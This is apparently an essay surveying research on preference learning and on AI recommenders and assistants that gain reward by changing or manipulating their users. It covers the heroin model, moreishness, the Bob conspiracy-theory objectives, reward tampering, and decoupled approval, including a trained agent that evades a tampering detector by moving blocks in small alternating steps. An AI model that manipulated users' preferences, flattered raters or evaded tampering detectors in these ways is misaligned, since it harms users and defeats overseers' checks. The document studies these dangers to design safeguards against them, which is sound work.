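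A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, notes that if two theories of gravity always make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use. But the choice between two theories of a person's preferences matters a great deal, even if both predict the same behaviour, because the machine will act on the preferences it attributes to that person.

### When the machine can change the person

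A complete policy includes what a person would do after someone had drugged her or operated on her brain. Armstrong and Mindermann use this to describe the wireheading of humans. In their model, the machine can either leave a person alone to pursue her real reward or override her so that she perfectly pursues a substitute it chooses. She may be rational throughout, and want different things depending on whether the machine has interfered. Or her wants may never have changed, and the interference stopped her from acting on them. Most of us would give the second explanation for forced brain surgery, but both predict everything she does.

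A machine might override her even if it considered the first explanation unlikely. Call its probability ε. Leaving her alone is worth the same under either explanation, while overriding her has an expected value of

ε × (value of the substitute) + (1 − ε) × (what is left of her real reward).

Suppose leaving her alone is worth 10, the substitute is so easy to achieve that it is worth 100, and pursuing it reduces her real reward only to 9.5. If ε is 1%, overriding her is worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, so the machine overrides her. If pursuing the substitute reduced her real reward to zero, the machine would override her only if ε were above 10%. A little uncertainty is therefore enough to justify mild interference, but eliminating her real reward takes more uncertainty or a much larger substitute reward.

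Even if the machine knew a person's real reward for certain, she would not be completely protected. If she pursues that reward imperfectly, the machine does better by taking over and making her pursue it perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model does not yet account for self-determination.

Armstrong's post *Heroin model* works through a similar case with numbers. A machine can either force heroin on a person or not. She then seeks heroin strongly or moderately, is indifferent to it, or avoids it moderately or strongly. Her responses hardly matter in themselves, but they are the machine's evidence of what she wants. She will strongly seek heroin if the machine forces it on her and moderately avoid it otherwise.

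The machine starts out thinking that she probably dislikes heroin. It gives a probability of 0.45 to strong dislike, under which forcing it on her is worth −2 and refraining is worth 2. It gives another 0.45 to mild dislike, with values of −1 and 1. Even if the remaining 0.1 all went to a strong liking for heroin, the expected values would be

- forcing: 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15
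- refraining: 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.15.

So it leaves her alone.

Suppose that before acting, the machine learns exactly how she would respond in each case. It also assumes that she is rational, so that her responses always match her wants. It can no longer conclude that she simply dislikes heroin, because then she would not seek it out after an injection. The only possibility left is a compound preference, in which she strongly wants heroin if the machine has forced it on her and mildly prefers to avoid it if not. Under this preference, Armstrong gives forcing a value of 2, because it satisfies a strong want, and refraining a value of 1, so the machine forces heroin on her.

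Better prediction made the machine behave worse because the machine wrongly assumed that she would still be rational after a forced injection, and so took her craving for a real want. If it had assumed that heroin overwrites what people want, her craving after an injection would not have been evidence of her real wants, and her avoidance beforehand would have been evidence of mild dislike. More data can't correct the mistake, since both assumptions predict every response. The machine also doesn't regard itself as manipulating anyone, because it treats her preference as a fixed fact that it has discovered. Some designers had hoped that treating preferences this way would be a safeguard.

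One reader of the post suggested replacing the heroin with a sock. If someone gives you a single sock, you may well look for another, but nobody has wronged you. The model has the same structure in both cases, so something outside that structure must explain the difference between them.

The most serious objection in the comments on *Heroin model* concerns the machine's comparison of 2, the value of forcing heroin on the person, with 1, the value of refraining. She never chooses whether the machine will force heroin on her, so her behaviour doesn't show how good one branch is compared with the other. If 1,000 were subtracted from the value of everything that happens after an injection, she would still seek heroin just as strongly, because all her options in that branch would fall by the same amount. But forcing would then be worth −998, and the machine would refrain. Its decision therefore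 depends on the zero point that its prior beliefs set for each branch.

As a remedy, the commenter suggested checking whether the person tries to bring about or prevent whatever separates the two branches. If she does neither, the machine should count the branches as equally good, so it gains nothing by interfering. Armstrong agreed that the branches need a common scale. He explained that his original version of the machine estimated the size of a reward from later behaviour, so it treated frantic seeking as a sign that heroin was very rewarding. The commenter asked why the seeking should not be a sign that going without was very unpleasant, and Armstrong conceded the point. He still thought that a person whose hopes for art and meaning had given way to a single desire for heroin would be easier to satisfy. The commenter replied that she might want twice as much heroin as the machine could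 supply.

The objection refutes any claim that a well-informed machine of this kind must force heroin on people. But it doesn't save the idea of learning preferences from behaviour, because the outcome now depends on a number that a person's behaviour doesn't reveal. The proposed remedy works best when people can see the change coming, since resisting an injection shows which future they prefer. People whose tastes shift over a year of recommendations may never have had a reason to resist.

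### Two selves and a bowl of crisps

The same confusion can do harm even when nobody is injected with anything. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato crisps. She may want the host to refill it, or she may hope he will take it away. They built a model of online media around this problem, in which the platform sincerely wants to benefit its users.

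Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. She looks at one item after another, and after each there is a probability p that it hooks the impulsive self, which moves on to the next without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item for as long as it stays interested, and its interest survives each item with probability q. Time spent elsewhere is worth W per item. Once the reflective self has had enough, she can leave only when the impulsive self lets go. On average,

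items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each line covers the part of the visit she values, and the second covers the part where she is stuck.

When v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, a user views 10 items and gains 5 if the content has no moreishness (p = 0). If the platform raises p to 0.8, she views 14 items and gains only 1. If it instead leaves p at 0 and makes the content interesting for longer, raising q to about 0.93, she also views 14 items but gains 7. A platform that tracks only the length of visits can't distinguish these two changes and will count both as improvements.

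If the platform keeps raising p, visits get longer until p reaches about 0.83, where she views 15 items and gains nothing. Above that level, the reflective self foresees a loss and stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing that changes, the level that produces the longest visits always leaves the user with no net benefit. They think this could explain why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

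Moreishness isn't always bad, because benefit can rise with p before it falls if more absorbing items are also more valuable. If v rises by 0.4 as p goes from 0 to 1, the user gains most, about 6, when p is 0.5. The platform gets its longest visits when p is about 0.9, where the user again gains nothing. Whether more use means less benefit depends on what other qualities of the content change with p.

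Kleinberg and colleagues model craving rather than replaced desires, since what each of the user's two selves wants stays the same throughout. They also assume from the start that the reflective self's wants are the real ones. Armstrong and Mindermann say nobody can learn that sort of assumption from behaviour, though most people would grant this one.

If behaviour reflects both preferences and irrationalities, a system that learns to predict behaviour will learn about both. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) simulates a program that picks one video a day out of 1,000 and scores a point if the user watches to the end. Five features of each video appeal to the user's preferences. Five others, such as cliffhangers, exploit her irrationalities without benefiting her. A close match on either set makes her more likely to finish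 the video.

A program that had complete information about its users got them to finish about 77% of the videos, compared with about 46% for one that always picked the video they would most enjoy. But users of the first program got an average reward of about −2.4, and users of the second got about +3, where 0 is what they would have got from doing something else. Among the programs that aimed at finished videos, the one that started with information only about users' preferences served them best, but its results for them got worse as it learned their weaknesses.

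The average for the first program's users is negative because Gorman and Armstrong arbitrarily set the value of a perfectly matched video at 10. If they had set it at 13, every average would have been 3 points higher, and this one would have been slightly positive. The gap between the two programs would have been the same. It arises even though the first program had exact information about its users' preferences, because the program had no incentive to use that information for their benefit.

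Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for a system to learn people's values directly than to learn their biases and then infer their values from behaviour. This advice is hard to follow because a system cannot infer values from behaviour without some account of people's biases.

### What speech and background knowledge add

People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that we must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that we didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and not having a good time. Nobody knows how many such assumptions a machine would need, and Gorman and Armstrong think a full list would be far too long to write by hand.

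Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour the simpler assumption that people's mistakes are mostly the kind a mind with limited time and computing power would make. That would make the reversed person who wants to be ill much less plausible, because finding the worst option every time takes as much work as finding the best. It helps less with the addict, whose craving doesn't look like a way to save effort.

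Speech helps a great deal in identifying preferences if we assume that people usually mean what they say when they have nothing to gain by lying. This assumption is modest, and it would settle many cases that purchases leave open. We need it because the addict's plea to her doctor is, strictly speaking, more behaviour, which could also be explained by supposing that she is lying. The assumption no longer helps once the machine controls what people gain by their answers. In the *Heroin model* discussion, Armstrong imagines the machine asking an addict whether some reward function is truly hers, and promising heroin if she says yes. If the machine believed her answer, it could attribute any preference it liked to her.

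Looking inside a person's head might help too. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice has a strong hand and stays in against Bob, who is betting confidently. She may want his money and think her cards will win. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by losing, and think from his manner that his cards are better. Her move is the same either way, but her reasoning differs, and a readable copy of it would show which explanation is right. For a real brain, someone would first have to work out which activity represents "my cards" and which represents "Bob's confidence".

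Current language models have learned many of these shared assumptions from text. A model told about an addict who keeps buying heroin and keeps asking for treatment will very likely conclude that she wants to quit. So the impossibility result is less of an obstacle for an assistant that talks to people than for a program that only counts clicks. But an assistant rewarded for the number of suggestions a user accepts would still have the same problem as the video program that had complete information about its users.

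## Formal models of the incentive to change the user

Gorman and Armstrong's video program exploited its users' weaknesses but could not give them new ones. A system that can alter its users has another way to raise its score. Premise 3 of the wireheading argument is that altering people is easier than serving them, and several research groups have built mathematical models of when that is true.

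### Changing the judge or fooling the judge

Everitt and colleagues sort reward tampering by whether a system interferes with its reward function, which turns information about the world into a number, or with the information itself. Tampering with the function includes overwriting the program that computes the score. Some versions of Super Mario, for example, contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, and a capable game-playing system might use it to set its own score. Feedback tampering also counts as tampering with the function, because it interferes with the training that shapes it. In a hypothetical example of tampering with the information, a self-driving car finds a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and it stops driving.

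When a user's approval sets the reward, this division is between deceiving her and changing her. A coding assistant that fakes a test result gives her false information to judge by. If it gradually persuades her that tests don't matter, it changes how she judges. Only the persuasion is feedback tampering in the sense that matters for wireheading humans.

Everitt and colleagues use a small grid game to show how a system can get more reward by tampering with its reward function. The system pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks instead. If the system visits the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares switch the scores for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1 whenever the system steps on them. The system gets the most reward by setting both scores to +1 and pushing all the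 rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

### What a diagram can rule out

A causal influence diagram is a way to look for such incentives without working out any numbers. Squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for other variables, and arrows run from causes to effects. In a diagram of a video feed, one path might run from today's recommendation to the user's tastes tomorrow, and then to tomorrow's clicks. Another might run directly from the recommendation to a click today, because the video suits the tastes the user already has. The designers want the system to earn its reward by the direct path.

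Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, changing the user's tastes is a means to reward if the system can cause the change and the change then raises the reward. This requires a path of arrows in the diagram from a decision, through the user's tastes, to a reward. Without such a path, changing her tastes cannot help the system, whatever the probabilities and reward values are.

A path in the diagram does not prove that an incentive exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another. If every taste were equally easy to satisfy, the path through the user's future tastes would still be there, but the system would gain nothing by changing them. The diagram also has to include every influence. Several of Everitt and colleagues' results assume that the reward function cannot itself affect the world. That assumption is reasonable if the reward function is a file on a server,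 but false if it is a person's tastes, because those determine what she does next.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces the broader idea of an influence incentive. A system has this incentive if every optimal policy would make the user's reward function develop differently than it would without the system, even if only as a side effect. A system could therefore have an influence incentive even if no path in its diagram runs through the user's later tastes.

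### A reward function that moves

Carroll and colleagues call their model a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ is the set of possible states of the user's mind, as far as they affect how she scores events.
- A is the set of actions the system can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves from s to s′ and the user from θ to θ′ after action a.
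- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a user in state θ gives to that step.

An ordinary decision process has one reward function, so "maximise the total" fully specifies the goal. In this model, the same user may score the same event differently before and after a change, so the designers must also choose which scores count. θ covers beliefs, moods and cravings as well as preferences, because current methods of learning rewards can't reliably separate them. The model therefore doesn't distinguish a user who has come to enjoy something from one who craves it or one whose aims have changed.

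The most natural choice may be to score each moment by what the user thinks at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. Over a planning horizon of H steps it is

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_{H−1}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H).

A feed that uses reinforcement learning to maximise total clicks has roughly this objective, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment.

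In their main example, the system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and a step without exposure turns him back. He scores the system's actions as follows.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he starts out | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

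Doing nothing for H steps earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 once and 100 each time after that, or 100H − 200 in all. With a horizon of one step, doing nothing wins by 10 to −100, and with two steps it wins by 20 to 0. With three steps influence wins by 100 to 30, and its lead grows by 90 with each further step. (Two tables in the paper's appendix give lower thresholds for Bob, which do not fit these scores.)

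A short horizon protects Bob only if he doesn't start out as a conspiracy theorist. If he does, showing him more conspiracy theories earns the system 100 immediately and stopping earns −100, so even a system that looks only one step ahead will keep him as he is.

Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers to tell a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge, but once she is energised she is glad of it and wants more. Many people who object to what happens to Bob would approve of the trainer. Since the numbers are the same in both cases, the mathematics can show that a system gains by changing someone, but not whether the change is bad for her.

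Real-time reward also adds up scores from different versions of a person as if they were in the same units. In another of the paper's examples, the user initially gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Once influenced, she gives them 25 and 20. Both versions of her would rather be left alone. Yet over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system therefore does best by influencing her, because the influenced version gives higher scores to both options.

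The heroin model had the same difficulty, since a person's behaviour could not show how good life after an injection was compared with life without one. One could reply that the 25 and the 5 are not comparable, but a company that counts clicks cannot say this, because its software gives every click the same value, however much the user has changed.

### The theorem about long horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove that real-time reward creates an influence incentive under fairly simple conditions. The environment is deterministic, with finitely many states and actions. The user has two possible reward functions and starts with the first. The system can switch her to the second only by taking a particular action in a state it can reach, and she can never switch back. Let r_after be the long-run average reward per step that some policy earns after she has switched, and let r_never be the highest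 long-run average of any policy that never switches her. If r_after is greater than r_never, then every optimal policy switches her when the horizon is long enough.

In the proof, switching her loses a limited amount, C, but gains roughly ε at each step. After H steps, the policy that switches her is ahead by roughly εH − C, which is positive once H is large enough.

Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he can switch back. But if his conversion were permanent, and as a conspiracy theorist he scored more conspiracy theories at 11 instead of 100, the first exposure would earn the system −100 instead of the 10 it gets for doing nothing, a loss of 110. Each later step would gain it only 1. Converting him would still earn a higher total over a horizon of 112 steps or more.

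So a tiny advantage is enough to make converting Bob worthwhile if the system plans far enough ahead and weights every step equally. If it weighted each step 1% less than the one before, the later gains would total at most 99, and converting this version of Bob would never be worthwhile. The theorem's equal weighting matters because designers of reinforcement learning systems often discount later rewards.

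The theorem resolves one doubt about premise 3, that rewiring people might take an enormous effort. The gains eventually outweigh any single finite effort, provided that the later average already includes any upkeep. But the theorem assumes, rather than shows, that changed people are easier to satisfy on average, and the incentive follows from that assumption.

### When looking ahead helps

Longer horizons do not always make the problem worse. Carroll and colleagues describe three effects, which can work against each other. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because a system that looks only five steps ahead cannot learn in training to carry out a ten-step plan. It also leaves more time to make up for the initial losses from influence, as with Bob. But it can also take into account later losses that a short horizon leaves out.

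Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as an example of a hidden drawback. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the site less, so she clicks less later. A system that optimizes only for the next step always chooses clickbait, while one that optimizes over a longer horizon learns to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Carroll and colleagues say the same change might also help a system discover how to build addictive habits, which take more than one step to form, but that nobody has yet established whether real recommenders do this.

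Influencing the user is sometimes the better policy only at intermediate planning horizons. In an example from the appendix, influence yields a reward of −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step, while leaving the user alone yields 1 on every step. Influence is the better policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps and the worse one for shorter or longer horizons. A pleasure that wears off with repetition might follow this pattern, so the incentive to wirehead users need not keep growing as systems plan further ahead.

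It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. In 2016 YouTube chose each video separately, but picked the one it predicted would lead to the most viewing over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly retraining such a system on the results of its own recommendations leads, in theory, to the same policy as planning the whole session. The proof assumes accurate predictions and an audience that behaves consistently, and real platforms have neither. Still, the measure a company picks may matter more than the number of recommendations its software considers at once. For example, Cursor's simplified reward for Tab would not have been short-sighted if it had scored each suggestion by how much the programmer used Tab over the next month.

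### Asking for a verdict at the end

People often judge better with hindsight, so it might seem wiser to wait and ask the user what she thinks of the whole experience. Under this final-reward objective, the user's last state of mind scores every step:

R_θ_H(s₀, a₀, s₁) + … + R_θ_H(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H).

The result is worse for Bob than before. A single exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist, and looking back he scores that exposure at 100, while doing nothing would have earned 10. Influencing him now scores higher than doing nothing from the first step, because he, having already changed, scores the exposure by his new preferences and not by the original ones, which would have given it −100.

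Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to the usual way of training language models on human ratings. A rater reads a whole answer before marking it, so the answer can persuade her before she gives the mark. They suggest that flattery, an authoritative tone and hiding information could earn reward in this way. They admit that applying the idea of preference change to someone reading a single answer is a stretch. The rater's preferences are also probably much the same when she reads the next answer, so the effect is closer to feedback gaming than to a lasting change in what she wants. It would be closer to feedback tampering if a company trained its assistant on ratings that users gave after months of conversation.

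Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either permits unwanted influence or leaves the system able to do very little.

### Simulated audiences

In the Bob model, the researchers chose the user's only two states of mind. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a learning algorithm would find a strategy of changing the user on its own. Its simulated users chose items from lists, and their tastes shifted over time according to a model from an earlier study of how people form preferences. The researchers compared a recommender that used reinforcement learning to maximise long-run engagement with one that considered only the next choice, and with one that picked items at random, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

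The long-run recommender drove almost everyone's tastes to the same spot. The short-sighted one pushed them the same way, but less strongly. With random items, tastes stayed fairly spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. The researchers also used a measure that penalizes a recommender for causing shifts in taste that differ from those they considered safe, such as the drift under random items. The long-run recommender scored 35% worse on it than the short-sighted one. Ordinary measures of engagement would not reveal the problem, because a system that completely overwrote a user's tastes would still score well as long as the user stayed engaged.

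The short-sighted recommender shifted users' tastes even though it gained nothing from their future tastes, so some of the shift was a side effect of making recommendations. The extra shift under the long-run recommender is better evidence for an incentive. The simulation shows that an ordinary algorithm can learn to act on that incentive when users' tastes can be changed and some tastes produce more engagement. The researchers built both conditions into their simulated users, and they note that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind real recommenders exert.

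In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew argue that people can lose options even when an assistant knows exactly what they value. They simulate a person who repeatedly chooses among four options of equal average value. In the first version, the options succeed 100%, 25%, 10% and 1% of the time and yield rewards of 1, 4, 10 and 100. The person picks at random, and an assistant watches 10,000 choices and estimates which option is best. Each option should rank first about 25% of the time, but the four do so 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time because the assistant's estimates vary more for the riskier options. Even a perfectly informed and well-meaning assistant can therefore favour some options without good reason.

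In the later versions, random events raise and lower the value of each option to the person. Without an assistant, she keeps choosing all four about equally often. The researchers then add an assistant that recommends whichever option it thinks she values most, and each recommendation slightly raises that option's value to her. This increase is only 1/200 the size of the random changes, but one option eventually displaces the others.

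Small nudges can add up to a large change if they all go in the same direction. Suppose each random push moves a value one unit up or down. After 10,000 pushes, the value will typically have moved about 100 units, because most of the pushes cancel out. Nudges of only 0.005 units, all in the same direction, would move it 50 units after 10,000 steps.

The researchers programmed the nudge into the simulation, and this assistant does not plan to change anyone. The result therefore shows what a small, steady bias can do, but not whether real recommendations have one. The person ends up with more reward than she would have had without the assistant, so a company that measured her satisfaction would record an improvement. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew call this type of result catastrophic for humanity's future. That is a strong conclusion to draw from four options that were equally good to begin with,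 though the loss would matter more if the options were careers or political views.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model whole populations of people with personal assistants, and the danger there is that people change too little. Each assistant keeps an estimate, M, of its user's values, V, and pulls her toward that estimate, which lags behind her. Meanwhile she learns from experience, which pulls her toward the values, E, that suit current social conditions. If we leave out her friends and random change, the rules for each step are

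change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M).

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, w is how fast she learns from experience, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its estimate. If social conditions change at a steady speed v, her values trail them by (v/w)(1 + α/λ). With no pull, the gap is v/w. If α is 0.2 and λ is 0.05, the gap is five times as large.

Tomašev and colleagues also describe "trust traps". In their model, people use an assistant more when it agrees with them, so a person and her assistant can both fall out of date while she continues to trust it. Nothing in the model rewards the assistant for keeping her out of date. An assistant could therefore have a large effect on what people value, perhaps by keeping their values as they are, without any incentive to make them easier to please.

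### From the models to real assistants

The results about influence incentives describe the best possible policy, which training may not find. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) offers three readings of the claim that AI systems have preferences. On a literal reading, a system's preferences are whatever its training has reinforced. On a metaphorical reading, they are only a useful way to describe how it behaves. Neither reading guarantees a system that searches every possible plan for the highest reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that the system has tried, and a strategy like converting Bob loses 100 points before it earns anything. A system that learned only by trial and error might give up after the first loss, although a more capable one could work out in advance that the loss was worth taking. Training can sometimes overcome this obstacle, since some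 language models have learned to exploit users when researchers trained them on approval.

In these models, the system also learns from the people it influences. Everitt and colleagues concentrate on systems that learn while they are in use, because a system that acts in the same world where its reward is computed can increase that reward by tampering. Composer kept learning from its users, so it fits that description much better than an assistant trained against a frozen preference model.

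Every measure of influence needs a baseline, but it is often unclear what a person would have been like without the system. Even a feed of random videos influences people, so it isn't a neutral baseline. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests that the right baseline depends on the setting: it may be minimal intervention in some cases, but for an educational assistant it might be a human tutor. If someone has used assistants since childhood, nobody could observe how they would have developed under either baseline.

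Finally, the system must be able to influence the user. The long-horizon theorem assumes an action that is certain to change the user permanently, whereas real people resist, get bored and drift back. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues also assume that the user's possible reward functions, and how she moves between them, are already known. They say this strengthens their conclusion, because choosing a good objective is hard even with perfect knowledge. But it weakens the paper as a forecast of what present systems will do, since a system that doesn't know how to change a person may do better by giving her what she asked for. A superintelligence would presumably know much more about how people change, so this obstacle should matter less as systems improve.

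## Objectives designed to remove the incentive, and what they cost

A system that knows how to change people is much less dangerous if it gains nothing by doing so. Under real-time and final reward, once the system has changed a user's preferences, she scores that change by her new preferences. Most proposals therefore have a different version of her do the scoring, such as the person she was at the start or the person she would have been without the system.

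### Which version of the user keeps the score

The simplest proposal is to score every future step by what the user wants now, which Carroll and colleagues call initial reward. Later changes in the user's tastes don't affect the score, so the system can't raise it by making those tastes easier to satisfy. A feed with this objective won't turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, however far ahead it plans, because he initially values conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10.

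But if Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will show him more at every step. If he recovers, it will try to convert him back. Relearning his preferences each year may not help, because after a year of reading conspiracy theories he will probably ask for more. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a patient called Charlie wants while he still approves of his unhealthy habits of thought, and then encourages those habits.

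A system can even have an incentive to stop its user from changing her mind. In the grid game with rocks and diamonds, suppose the system plans by its current reward function, which wrongly rewards rocks, but takes into account that it will later follow whatever function it then has. It avoids the user, who would correct the function. Everitt and colleagues remove this incentive by having the system plan as if its current function would guide all its later actions. The system then has no reason to avoid the correction and ends up gathering diamonds. Like several of their other results, this doesn't carry over to a person's tastes, which themselves affect the world.

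Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how initial reward can go wrong. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He hasn't acted on it, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he became a poet, he would hate it and assign a reward of −10 to every further step. Judged by his original ambition, the assistant's best plan is still to make him a poet and keep him one. So an objective that was supposed to ignore changes in Derek requires the assistant to change him, and leaves him miserable.

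Another option is to score each step by what the user would have wanted at that point if the system had never acted. This allows for changes in preference that would have happened anyway. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist but would recover on his own, the system shows him one more conspiracy theory, which he still wants, and then stops. It doesn't help Derek, who would have gone on dreaming of poetry without the assistant, so the system still scores its steps by his old ambition. Everitt and colleagues also point out that such a system may disregard a correction that the user would not have made without it. If the user changes her mind because of something true that the assistant told her, the system doesn't count her new opinion.

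Designers could instead forbid the system from influencing preferences. It could maximise real-time reward, but only with policies under which the user's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system. This prevents all wireheading that works by changing what people want, including accidental cases, but it also rules out a tutor who gets a pupil interested in history. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues tried, the only policy left was to do nothing.

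Their own proposal, ParetoUD, permits influence when every version of the user agrees. A policy π qualifies if

expected score of π under R_θ ≥ expected score of doing nothing under R_θ, for every state of mind θ she could reach.

A policy qualifies only if none of a user's possible selves would rather go without it. A language course qualifies, for example, if the user would welcome it both as a beginner and as a fluent speaker. Among the qualifying policies, the system picks one for which no other qualifying policy would make one possible self better off without making another worse off. The rule gets stricter as systems become more capable, because a system that could turn people into almost anyone would have to satisfy a much wider range of possible selves.

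The table takes all eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare and applies them to Bob's scores. It assumes a planning horizon of at least three steps, except where the objective sets it to one.

| Whose scores count | Bob starts as himself | Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment (real-time reward) | Converts him | Keeps him converted |
| Bob at the end (final reward) | Converts him | Keeps him converted |
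| Bob at the start | Leaves him alone | Keeps him converted |
| Bob as he would have been without the system | Leaves him alone | Shows one more theory, then stops |
| Bob at each moment, with influence forbidden | Leaves him alone | Stops at once |
| Bob at each moment, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Keeps him converted |
| One version chosen by the designers, here the original Bob | Leaves him alone | Stops at once |
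| Every possible Bob, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Stops at once |

Several of these objectives look satisfactory until we apply them to Diana and her AI trainer. Her scores are the same as Bob's, so no objective can get her to exercise without also converting him. Carroll and colleagues find all eight objectives either too permissive or too cautious. Their small, invented examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

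### Feedback that the system cannot earn by changing the judge

Some designs still have the user rate the assistant but change what her ratings can reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) starts from the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction. The assistant might get her addicted to games, because that would make her easier to predict and so easier to please.

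Their test environment is a simulation with no users, though. An avatar collects apples in a three-dimensional room, and the distance between two blocks on the floor represents the rating it receives. The avatar can push either block. Pushing one distorts only the next rating, while pushing the other distorts every later rating, much as a lasting change in the user's preferences would.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained several kinds of agent in this room for *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). The standard reinforcement learning agent tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and collected almost no apples. The researchers then penalized tampering, using a detector that had caught every case of it by an agent trained without the detector. The agent trained with this penalty learned to move the blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered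 in 84% of episodes.

The method that worked was decoupled approval. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks for a rating of the other, and the rating is used to update only the action it asked about. Suppose an assistant can help or flatter. The user's honest ratings are 5 for helping and 2 for flattery, but being flattered improves her mood so much that she adds 10 to her next rating. Ordinary training compares 5 for helping with 12 for flattery. Under decoupled approval, the action carried out doesn't depend on the action being rated, so if the assistant flatters half the time, her good mood adds an average of 5 to both ratings. Helping then averages 10 and flattery 7, the same 3-point difference as in her honest ratings.

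In the apple room, the two decoupled agents tampered in 6% and 12% of episodes. An agent that received the true rewards directly, and so had nothing to gain from the blocks, disturbed them in 6%. Agents that planned only one step ahead, but received feedback on the action they had just taken, tampered in 18% and 26%. They collected apples as intended until they came close to a block and then grabbed it.

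The proof behind decoupled approval assumes that tampering raises every rating by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think this is too strong for many real settings, because some actions raise the ratings of that action in particular. Changing what a person values does exactly this. Bob's conversion makes him rate conspiracy theories higher and being left alone lower. Suppose he gives his rating after the system has acted, and the system shows him conspiracy theories with probability p. The average ratings are then

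- leaving him alone: 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p
- showing a conspiracy theory: −100(1 − p) + 100p = −100 + 200p.

Leaving Bob alone gets the better rating only while p is below about 35%. Training would therefore make a system that rarely shows conspiracy theories show them even less, and make one that often shows them show them even more. This is still better than ordinary training on ratings given afterwards, where the converted Bob's 100 always beats the original Bob's 10. The result fits a suggestion by Uesato and colleagues that the method may still work when actions that influence the ratings in this way are rare enough.

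Decoupled approval also needs a user who can judge an action's long-term consequences without seeing them. In the experiments, a neural network trained on the true rewards made these judgments, so the results don't measure how well people would make them.

Process-based feedback is a looser version of the same idea. People rate each action on its merits, and the system isn't rewarded for how satisfied they feel at the end. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) argue in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that this removes the incentive to make users easier to satisfy, because a later change in their preferences can't raise the score of the action that caused it. The system's actions can still change users' preferences, but training doesn't favour such changes.

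The experiments covered only school mathematics. A language model trained on correct final answers answered 23.5% of problems incorrectly, and one trained to imitate people's worked solutions answered 22.3% incorrectly. But raters found a faulty step in about 20% of the first model's correct answers and 11% of the second's, though they disagreed a good deal about what was faulty. The difference might be larger for an assistant, because a bad step in mathematics usually makes the final answer wrong, whereas manipulating a user may improve her final rating. The drawback of rating steps is that the rater has to understand them. A computer can optimise a chip layout using measurements of power and area, but a person needs to know how to design chips to rate each design decision.

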